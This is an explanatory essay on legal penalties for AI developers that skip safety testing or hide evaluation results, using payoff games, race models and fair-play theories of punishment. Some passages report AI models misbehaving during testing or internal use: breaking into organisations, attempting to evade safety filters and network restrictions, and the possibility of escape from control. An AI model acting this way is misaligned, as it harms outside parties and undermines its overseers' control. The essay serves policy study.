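# Legal Penalties for AI Developers That Skip Safety Testing or Withhold Evaluation Results

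## Safety testing, shared results and the kinds of legal penalty

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangers, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. The tests take time and money, and much of the benefit goes to the public and to rival companies. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* explained in late 2026 that the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary safeguards, while several states have begun to impose duties of their own. Legal penalties are one way to make a reluctant developer test its models and disclose the results.

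In pre-deployment testing, a developer checks a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before releasing the model or using it internally. The definition includes internal use because a model can do damage before customers have access to it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

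Evaluation sharing means giving test methods or results to a regulator, other developers or the public. In California, large frontier developers publish a summary of their safety assessments with each new model, and separately send a state office summaries of the risks from models in internal use. The state's law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both thresholds appear in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

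### What developers test for

Capability tests check whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, or do AI research without human direction. Some developers also check whether a model can deceive the people in charge of it. This list comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

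Safety testing usually starts with the cheapest method, benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a score. The developer compares the new model's results with those of an older model that it has already judged safe enough. If the new model does better and comes near a level of concern, experts choose an obstacle that they think holds back would-be attackers, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes it. The most demanding tests simulate a long stretch of an attack from start to finish.

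Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which measures how much access to a model improves people's performance, for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control participants had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

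After this and its other biological tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give the kind of help that calls for stricter protections under the company's own policy. It therefore released the model with those protections, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

A trial like this can justify precautions, but it cannot reliably measure the danger. Groups of ten are small, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that results vary with the choice of participants, the time allowed and the tasks. The organisers also give participants a clear goal and a place to work, which a real attacker would have to arrange alone.

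Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts by the model to get round safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections hold under attack. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

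### What the testing costs

Safety testing costs look modest for companies of this size. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely capability testing costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. The head of one testing company told Axios that a hard cybersecurity test needs unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a whole government testing body would cost up to $84 million, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the tests. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026.

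Time and skilled people are scarcer. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that benchmark comparisons take days and expert-led tests on a model near a level of concern take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. It calls full simulations "extremely resource intensive" and doubts they are feasible for every model. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

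Safety work also takes computing power, and a chip that the safety team is using neither earns revenue nor improves the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats safety research, capability research and customer service as competing uses of the same chips. Its reference split is 5 percent for safety research, 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for serving customers.

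Delay is probably the largest cost, though also the hardest to estimate. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the early training of its next model by six weeks to strengthen safety and security. He wrote of "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and compliance teams, and more than 100 other staff were to follow (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Testing accounts for only part of that effort. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). This is weak evidence against the view that investors always punish caution, since it is a single price movement eleven days after the company's stock market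 debut.

### Skipping tests, hiding results and free-riding

A developer can skip testing, or rush it so much that it finds little. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, often through a single connection with a usage cap that they share with other testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published testing times from three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.6 to four weeks for the evaluation group METR with GPT-5. Miclchen collected the figures with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked them, so individual entries may be wrong. The European Union's code of practice for frontier models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods.

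These testing periods applied only to outside groups. Developers do most of the testing themselves and may have had longer. Still, Apollo Research, another outside group, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Rushed testing is also harder to penalize than skipped testing, because someone must first decide how much testing is enough.

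A developer can instead run the test properly and hide the result, leaving customers, regulators and rivals unaware of a danger it knows about. OpenAI did the opposite in August 2026, when it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published before Astra's release, that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber danger on its own scale. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how developers and evaluators should disclose results or act on them. Some details should stay private in any case, because a full account of how a model helped to plan a bioweapon would also help others plan one.

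Free-riding means benefiting from others' safety work without contributing to it. In a 2023 essay applying the idea to AI, the philosopher Tim Juvshik compared it to a city where everyone wants a subway but each resident would rather let the others pay for it. An AI developer free-rides when it uses its rivals' published test methods and learns from their reported accidents while publishing nothing itself. Such a developer may test its own models carefully and break no rules.

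A duty to test would penalize developers that skip safety tests, and a duty to disclose those that hide bad results. Neither would penalize a company that tests thoroughly and reports to the regulator in confidence but shares no results with its rivals.

### What there is to share

Shared safety work includes published methods. The UK government's AI Security Institute has released an open-source framework for running evaluations, which any developer can use without paying for its design.

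Shared test sets become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi, a vice president at Cisco, told Axios that if every company scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Someone then has to pay for a harder benchmark that everyone can use.

Incident reports also spread lessons, because a competitor that reads them learns, with almost no effort, what to look for in its own test environments. Nine days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later disclosed similar cases, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them all.

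AI companies also share the public's trust, and one company can damage it for the rest. Scripps News said the OpenAI incident raised questions about whether the whole industry was moving too fast. It is hard to tell how much of that doubt came from the OpenAI incident, because three of OpenAI's rivals also had to explain break-ins within weeks.

### The legal tools, from publicity to prison

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) outlines several ways to secure compliance, from voluntary certification to an authority that can sanction developers to licences for releasing or even developing a model. The list below gives the tools available to a legislature, in rough order of severity.

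One kind of penalty is **publicity**. A regulator names the developer that skipped a test, or the law requires the developer to publish enough information for others to see that it skipped the test. Any pressure that follows comes from customers, investors and staff.

A **civil penalty** is a sum the developer pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release and fine violators for each day of violation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

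A court or regulator can issue an **order to stop**, which forbids the release or use of a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department could do this only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under licensing, by contrast, a developer may not release a model until it has permission.

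A **regulatory offence** is a crime created to enforce a safety or reporting rule. A person commits it by breaking the rule, whether or not harm follows. For example, a factory owner who runs a press without its guard can be guilty even if no worker is injured.

**Serious crime with imprisonment.** Prosecutors normally have to prove a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. The clearest example is an executive who knowingly gives a regulator a falsified test result. A company cannot go to prison, so this penalty applies only to individuals.

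The list is ordered by legal seriousness and stigma, and an order based on financial cost might be different. For a developer with a market value of around $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic had by the end of November 2026, six weeks off the market would presumably cost far more than a $1 million penalty.

### Penalties and damages

All of these tools apply when a developer breaks a rule, whereas damages are money that a court orders the person who caused an injury to pay to the person who suffered it. If a developer skips a required test and releases its model without causing harm, the state can collect a penalty, but nobody has a loss to claim for. In California, the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, but the law gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, as the National Law Review notes.

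"Strict liability" means different things in civil and criminal law. In criminal law, a strict-liability offence is one for which the prosecution need not prove intention, knowledge or carelessness on at least one element. If failing to file a test report were such an offence, a developer could be guilty because a clerical error kept its report from arriving, even if nobody was harmed. Some statutes allow a due-diligence defence, under which a defendant is acquitted if it proves that it took all reasonable care.

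Strict liability in tort (the law of civil wrongs) is a duty to compensate for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care. American courts have long applied it to blasting with explosives. Applied to AI, it could make a developer pay for an attack carried out with its model even if the developer had run every test, published every result and so committed no offence. The victim would still have to prove the harm and trace it to the model.

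Whether AI developers should face any of these sanctions depends on whether they gain by skipping tests or withholding results, whether free-riding on others' safety work deserves punishment, and what current laws and bills already require. If there is to be a penalty, it must also be settled how large it has to be to change a developer's choice, whether guilt should require proof of fault, and whether the company or the people who run it should be liable. It is also unclear how to get useful results shared, how anyone would discover that a test never took place, and whether the threat of damages could make penalties unnecessary.

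## Why a developer gains by skipping tests or keeping results

Suppose two hypothetical developers are about to release competing models, and each must decide whether to run its pre-deployment tests in full or skip them. If both test, each earns a profit of $600 million. If both skip, accidents and public distrust cut each developer's profit to $400 million. If only one skips, it reaches customers first and earns $800 million, leaving $100 million for the developer that tested.

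| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A skips** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A does not know whether B will test, so it has to consider both cases. If B tests, A earns 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1 by testing and 4 by skipping. A therefore earns more by skipping in either case. B faces the same figures and also skips, so each earns 4 instead of the 6 it would have earned if both had tested. Each company has made the choice that was best for it and is $200 million worse off as a result, not counting any harm to the public.

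This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Promises don't solve it, because if B believes A's promise to test, B still gains 2 by breaking its own.

The game changes if large customers refuse to buy from a developer that skips tests while its rival runs them, so that a developer that skips alone earns 5 instead of 8. A now does better by testing if B tests (6 versus 5), but still does better by skipping if B skips (4 versus 1). This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

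In an assurance game, both developers can still skip testing even though each would prefer that both test. Let p be the probability that B will test, as A judges it. A's average payoff is 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p, if it tests, and 5p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + p, if it skips. Testing is better only when p is above 3/4, so a developer that is 70% sure its rival will test will still skip.

In an assurance game, A will test if it has reliable proof that B is testing, and an outside inspector could supply that proof. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would skip testing even with that proof, because it gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. Getting A to test then requires changing the payoffs, and a legal penalty is one possible way to do that.

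A developer that cuts its own tests even when it is confident that its rivals are testing is probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Skipped tests alone are not enough to tell which game developers are in, because both games can end that way. It would also help to know how much revenue a few weeks' lead brings in, whether customers later return to the slower company, and how many leave a company when they find out it has skipped a test. Published testing times are not enough either, because they don't include what each developer expected its rivals to do. Developers also choose how much to test, so a company that would never skip its tests entirely may still face a prisoner's dilemma over the last week of them.

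### Why useful evaluations go unbuilt or unshared

Evaluation sharing has a similar problem. Suppose a new test for cyberattack skills costs $4 million to build and is worth $2 million to each of five developers, or $10 million in total. A developer that builds the test alone would spend $4 million to gain $2 million, so nobody builds it, and the group forgoes a net gain of $6 million.

The five could split the cost at 0.8 each, and each would be 1.2 better off. But if four of them will build the test anyway and pay 1 each, the fifth does better by not contributing, since it still gains 2 without paying. Adding developers does not help. With twenty, the test would be worth 40 to the group, but a developer that built it alone would still lose 2.

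Now suppose each of the five developers can build a different test, with the same cost and value. If all of them build and share, each receives 10, spends 4 and nets 6. A developer that free-rides, building nothing while the other four build and share, nets 8. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Building a test costs a developer 4 and brings it 2, whatever the others do, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

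Some evaluations don't have this problem. A test worth 5 to its builder is worth building even if nobody else contributes. A government can also pay for one, as the UK did with the AI Security Institute's free evaluation framework.

Withholding results is slightly different from skipping tests, because the developer often has the results already. Sharing them takes little staff time, but it may drive away customers or save rivals work. If the developer would lose 1 by disclosing its results and each of four rivals would gain 2, it withholds them to avoid the loss, even though its rivals would gain 8 in total. Bad results are the most likely to stay private because they hurt sales the most.

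### What makes cooperation more likely

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the conditions under which AI companies might escape such traps. All three authors were then at OpenAI. The paper counts a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safe development, however hard it competes in everything else. It identifies five factors that favour cooperation, each of which corresponds to a feature of the two-developer example.

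| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | p rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | The 6 rises |
| Low exposure | A lone cooperator loses less | The 1 rises |
| Low advantage | A lone defector gains less | The 8 falls |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection costs more | The 4 falls |

The factors depend on one another. In the original example, trust alone doesn't change A's choice, because skipping earns more even when A is certain that B will test. Once a lone skipper earns only 5, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B, and lower exposure reduces the trust required. If a lone tester earned 3 instead of 1, perhaps because some customers were willing to wait for it, A would need to be only 50% sure that B will test, instead of 75%.

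Developers also have more reason to test because they release models repeatedly, and a company that skips tests this time may face a rival that skips them next time. Suppose developer B will test until developer A skips once, and will then always skip. A gains 2 now by skipping but loses 2 in every later round, so A does at least as well by testing if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The threat of retaliation works only if B can find out that A skipped. Askell and colleagues also warn that a sudden leap in AI capability could turn the contest into a single round by giving one developer a lead so large that later retaliation would not matter.

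Skipping tests gains a developer little if being first to market has little value. This can happen because companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. The incentive to skip tests is stronger in a close race, where a small gain in speed can change who wins.

Drug companies also race each other, but they generally don't compete by making their products less safe. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures. They also compare two self-regulation schemes. Observers generally rate the US nuclear industry's inspection body above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly in part because the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. This comparison is only weak evidence for penalties,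 since it covers just two schemes in very different industries.

### A race with a prize at the end

In the two-developer table, accidents appear only as a lower profit. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a mathematical model in which a developer that skips precautions moves faster but risks ruin. Two developers work for W rounds towards a prize, B, which represents supremacy in some field of AI. In each round they also share a smaller market benefit, b.

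A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. If it never takes precautions, it has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. If it skips them half the time, the probability is half as large. In each round, others may also discover its unsafe work, and it then earns nothing from the market that round.

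Developers in the model follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Han and colleagues assumed that developers tend to imitate whoever is earning more, rather than calculate the best move, and worked out which strategy would spread through the population.

When the prize is very large, the market benefit and the cost of precautions hardly matter, and the average payoffs per round become simple. Set the payoff to each of two safe developers, B/(2W), equal to 1. The other payoffs are then:

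- A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 0, because it loses the race.
- An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 2s(1 − p_r). It wins the whole prize instead of half, gets there s times as fast, and keeps its winnings only if there is no disaster.
- Two unsafe developers get s(1 − p_r) each.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > s(1 − p_r), so the lower boundary of the dilemma is p_r = 1 − 1/s.

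The upper boundary depends on which strategy spreads by imitation. In this model, that is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a property called risk dominance. Against one safe rival and one unsafe rival, a safe developer earns a total of 1 + 0, and an unsafe developer earns 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), or 3s(1 − p_r). Safe development therefore spreads when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

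If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, and 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%. The formulas and percentages match those Han and colleagues published.

| Probability of disaster (s = 1.5) | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Developers' choices conflict with their shared interest only in the middle region, and only part of that region is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains by being unsafe against a safe rival only when 2s(1 − p_r) is greater than 1, which at this speed means a disaster probability below 67%. The payoffs therefore form a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67% and an assurance game in the rest of the region, above 67%. At 75%, for example, a developer would stay safe if it were at least 60% sure that its rival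 would too.

The dilemma region widens with more competitors. With five developers, its upper boundary rises from 78% to 94% while the lower one stays the same, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. The chance of being found out affects neither boundary, since a developer that is found out loses one round's market income but the prize is unaffected. Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that adding sanctions to the model reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma region but also holds back useful innovation where the risk is low.

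Two results weaken the case for regulation. When the prize is so distant that market income matters more, developers are, under some conditions, too cautious for their own collective good. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, also found much less unsafe behaviour when developers compete on networks where a few have many connections and most have few. A regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. The leading AI companies mostly compete with all the others at once, which looks more like the original model than an uneven network.

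The percentages are based on an illustrative speed advantage of 1.5, so they are not estimates for real companies. That figure is probably high for testing alone. A developer that saves two weeks in a 26-week development cycle has an s of about 1.08, which reduces the lower boundary to about 8% and the upper one to about 69%. A smaller gain in speed therefore moves the dilemma to lower levels of risk.

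A bigger problem is that the model judges outcomes by the developers' own earnings. An extension spreads the losses from a disaster to the other racers, but neither version counts harm to the public. If skipping a test carries only a 2% chance of ruining the developer, the developers in the model are better off if all of them are unsafe. People who might die in the disaster could find the same 2% intolerable. The argument for a penalty would then rest on harm to outsiders, and it would be wrong to present the penalty as benefiting the developers.

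### People and language models in the race

People may not imitate success mechanically, as the model's players do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a similar race in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

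Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of losing everything, but the risk applied only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk, for someone who always chose Unsafe, was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose Unsafe 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time respectively.

Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. A 10% condition, added later, did produce more unsafe play.

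The payoffs may help to explain why risk mattered so little. Within a round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players only 1 each, so mutual recklessness harms the players only through the accumulated risk. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe expect about 7 each at a maximum risk of 90%, 27 at 60% and 61 at 10%, so there is no dilemma at 10%.

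In the most dangerous version of the game, with the risk set at 90%, constant recklessness is disastrous, but a single unsafe move can be a very good bet. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win a nine-round race and carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, so the expected payoff rises from 59 to about 99. Cutting one corner could be a similarly good bet in a winner-takes-all race between companies.

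The strongest pattern in the data was imitation of the rival. In one statistical model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for an effect of "falling behind", the phrase in the paper's title, is weaker. After two safe moves, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han label these findings exploratory and do not claim that one move caused the next. If the imitation is real, the players' behavior resembles an assurance game more than a prisoner's dilemma, since many players seem to have adjusted to what their rival did.

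*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same race, with the same payoffs. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

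These numbers are weak evidence of how an AI company would behave. When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt to describe the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not report this check for the seven models in the main comparison. The two models they tested in races with three to five players did not become steadily less safe as the group grew, but the payoffs also changed with group size.

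Han wrote or co-wrote all the race studies described here, so they do not independently confirm one another. The human experiment is the most useful for this question, but its players were members of the public competing for £2.

### Does the diagnosis fit real developers?

Real developers might test more than the 8/6/4/1 example predicts because of their reputation, their customers, the courts, and rules that they themselves ask for.

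**Reputation.** If a developer's rival tests, the developer no longer gains by skipping tests when doing so loses it more than 2 in future business. Whether it loses that much depends on whether anyone finds out. Askell and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to judge the safety of a complex AI system, and that waiting for accidents to reveal it exposes the public to the harm that testing is meant to prevent. A developer also has less reason to protect a reputation that it partly shares with its competitors.

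However, Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay for safety work, so developers may gain more from visible caution than the example assumes. The company also chose to delay when it could have gone ahead, which a simple one-round prisoner's dilemma does not predict.

Customer pressure should work best for reliability and security, and worst for the catastrophic risks that most concern legislators. A bank that buys an AI system can insist on seeing test results, and it has good reason to care whether the system leaks the bank's data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Askell and colleagues say companies will tend to neglect harm to third parties because the victims are not their customers.

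Existing liability law reduces the gain from skipping tests, but only by the damages a developer expects to pay. Harm may be hard to trace to one model, or it may exceed everything the company owns. Because the company can lose only its own assets, it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would just bankrupt it or be ten times worse, unless the law makes other developers pay the rest. Liability can also come too late if the technology moves faster than the courts.

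**Calls for binding rules.** Developers in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds everyone, since it would raise each one's earnings from 4 to 6. A developer that already tests while its rival skips would gain more, from 1 to 6. Some companies have asked for such rules. In 2018, Microsoft called for regulation requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill on frontier AI. These requests suggest that developers don't all believe they are better off when everyone skips tests.

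The requests are weaker evidence about which game the developers are in, because companies in an assurance game would welcome a binding rule too. A large company may also support a rule because it can absorb compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival, or because a mild federal law would replace stricter state ones. The content of a proposed rule is therefore more informative than a company's support for one. A developer that wants to escape a prisoner's dilemma needs a rule that lowers the payoff of any company that skips its tests, itself included, by more than 2, while a developer that mainly wants good publicity can support a much weaker rule.

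## Whether free-riding on others' safety work deserves punishment

A fee can change people's behaviour without implying that they did anything wrong, as when a city charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour to reduce traffic. Punishment also expresses condemnation, so it needs a reason beyond its usefulness. If usefulness were enough, a government would be justified in punishing a company it knew to be innocent whenever this would make other companies comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* calls this the most familiar objection to theories that justify punishment by its effects alone.

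Juvshik wants enforcement against AI developers to include hefty fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. He argues mainly that voluntary rules invite free-riding. That is a reason to enforce rules, but it doesn't show what a free-rider deserves. A free-rider might deserve punishment because it treats other developers unfairly, or because it endangers the public.

### The fair-play argument

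The argument from unfairness has five steps:

1. A group runs a cooperative scheme that benefits its members.
2. The members produce the benefit by accepting burdens, such as costs or limits on what they may do.
3. A free-rider takes the benefit and refuses the burden.
4. The free-rider thereby gains an unfair advantage over the members who did their part.
5. Punishment removes the advantage.

In 1955 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. In 1964 John Rawls added that the scheme must be just, that it must need nearly everyone's cooperation, and that each person must be able to gain by leaving the work to the rest. He also limited the duty to people who have accepted the benefits. Simmons quotes both versions in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979) and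 examines their conditions in turn.

Hart and Rawls argued for a duty of fairness, but people can break that duty without deserving punishment. Klosko's *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025) gives the example of Elvira, who eats her neighbours' food at a potluck supper but brings no dish. She has behaved badly, but few people would want the state to fine her.

Herbert Morris argued in 1968 that free-riding on others' self-restraint justifies punishment. In his view, everyone benefits when others restrain themselves by obeying the criminal law. A lawbreaker takes this benefit without restraining himself, so he "owes something to others", and the state may punish him to settle what he owes. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, defends Morris and argues that punishment also serves to assure law-abiding people that others will not exploit them. A developer in an assurance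 game needs this kind of assurance about its rivals. Dagger would still let the state punish only those who have broken the law, however much assurance it could create by punishing someone else.

### Whether there is a scheme

Developers that each test their own models do not necessarily form a cooperative scheme, just as shopkeepers do not form one by all locking their doors at night. Each developer may be protecting its own customers and reputation, with its rivals benefiting by accident. The developers would form a scheme if they agreed, for example, to pool their incident reports.

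Simmons sees no need for formal rules if a group divides its burdens fairly, so a scheme could exist before any statute. Its members would still need some idea of what each owes, and it is hard to say how many weeks of pre-deployment testing a developer owes its rivals or which results it should share with them.

A statute can settle whether free-riding deserves punishment. If the law requires every frontier developer to run certain tests, a developer that skips them gains an unfair advantage by saving money and time that its rivals had to spend. However, legislators can't justify the law by this unfairness, because it would not exist without the law. They need another reason to require the tests, presumably public safety.

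Dagger treats the whole legal order as the cooperative scheme, so anyone who breaks a law takes advantage of everyone who obeys. On this view, the state has the same reason to punish breaches of a testing law as breaches of a parking law. That reason doesn't help anyone decide whether the law should require testing.

Fairness also depends on who sets the terms of the scheme. Klosko imagines neighbours who spend a weekend trimming the trees on Clara's street and then demand that she repay them by painting the firehouse red. The trees may be worth that much effort to her, but the demand is unfair because the neighbours chose both their own task and hers. A small AI company could make the same complaint about a testing standard that the largest developers had written to suit themselves.

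### Benefits nobody asked for

In 1974 Robert Nozick argued that other people cannot put you in their debt just by doing things that benefit you. Suppose 364 of your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, broadcasting music and news. Nozick thought you would owe them nothing when your turn came, even if you had sometimes opened a window to listen. A developer could likewise say that it never asked its rivals to test their models, and that it cannot help benefiting when their care keeps customers confident in AI.

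Simmons answers Nozick by distinguishing between receiving a benefit and accepting it. The broadcasts are an "open" benefit, which people can't avoid without real inconvenience. Others are "readily available" benefits, which people have to go and get if they want them. In Simmons's example, Jones opposes a plan to dig a neighbourhood well, refuses to help pay for it, and then takes water from it every night. Simmons thinks Jones has a duty to contribute because he went out of his way to get the benefit, even though he never consented to the scheme and nobody misses the water.

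By this standard, public confidence in AI is an open benefit, and a developer usually owes its rivals nothing for merely enjoying it. Downloading a rival's test method is closer to taking water from the well. Until a statute requires testing, the fair-play argument applies better to developers that use shared evaluations without contributing than to developers that skip their own tests.

Klosko thinks people can owe a share even for benefits they never accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* lists his three conditions: the benefit must be worth the burden on the recipient, anyone can be presumed to want it, and the scheme must distribute benefits and burdens fairly. Protection from an epidemic started with an AI model's help could meet the second condition, but a shared test that saves a company $2 million probably could not. Simmons objects that Klosko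 is describing a duty to help supply essential goods, which has little to do with fairness. If Simmons is right, a developer should test because of the risk to the public, whether or not its rivals test.

### Whether "unfair advantage" describes the wrong

The philosopher Jean Hampton thought Morris had an "odd, even disturbing view of crime", because he treated a murderer's offence as gaining an advantage over people who restrain themselves, as if they would like to murder too. Dagger replies that free-riding naturally describes tax evasion, shoplifting and speeding, and that Hampton's own theory, that criminals degrade their victims, has more trouble explaining those offences. He also argues that tax evaders and murderers both treat other people as worth less than themselves, though to very different degrees.

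Skipping a compulsory safety test looks much more like tax evasion than like murder, because the test is a real burden that the company would like to avoid and its competitors have accepted. But Hampton's objection applies again if the untested model then helps someone to kill. People blame a drunk driver who hits a child for the harm to the child, not for getting home sooner than those who waited for a taxi.

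It is also unclear how to measure the advantage. In the earlier payoff example, a developer that skips tests alone gains $200 million and costs its rival $500 million, and either sum could be the debt. If the debt is the gain, a developer whose rushed launch fails owes nothing. Duus-Otterström argues that crimes without profit are a serious problem for traditional fair-play theories, but less of one for versions based on the losses a crime inflicts or on the offender's lack of entitlement to the benefits of the legal order. Bayern asks why, if punishment only evens out benefits and burdens, the state should punish offenders who have already lost what they gained. The same objection could apply to punishing a developer that withdrew its untested model after a week and refunded its customers.

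Philosophers still disagree about the theory. *Retributive Desert as Fair Play* (2015) defends Morris's account as the most plausible explanation of why criminals deserve punishment. Moraro, in *Review of Richard Dagger, Playing Fair*, finds that Dagger has not overcome the long-standing objections. For a testing law, measuring the advantage is a bigger problem than the objection about violent crime.

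### Endangering the public

A developer that releases an untested model may wrong the public whatever its rivals do. If only one company could build frontier models, it would have no competitors to treat unfairly, but it could still endanger people by releasing an untested model. If ten such companies all skipped their tests, none would have an advantage over the others, and the public would be worse off than if only one had skipped.

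The legal philosopher Antony Duff divides offences into attacks, in which the offender intends harm or a risk of harm, and endangerments, in which the offender does not (summarised in Ferrante, *Criminalizing Endangerment*). A developer that skips a test to save three weeks is guilty of endangerment at most.

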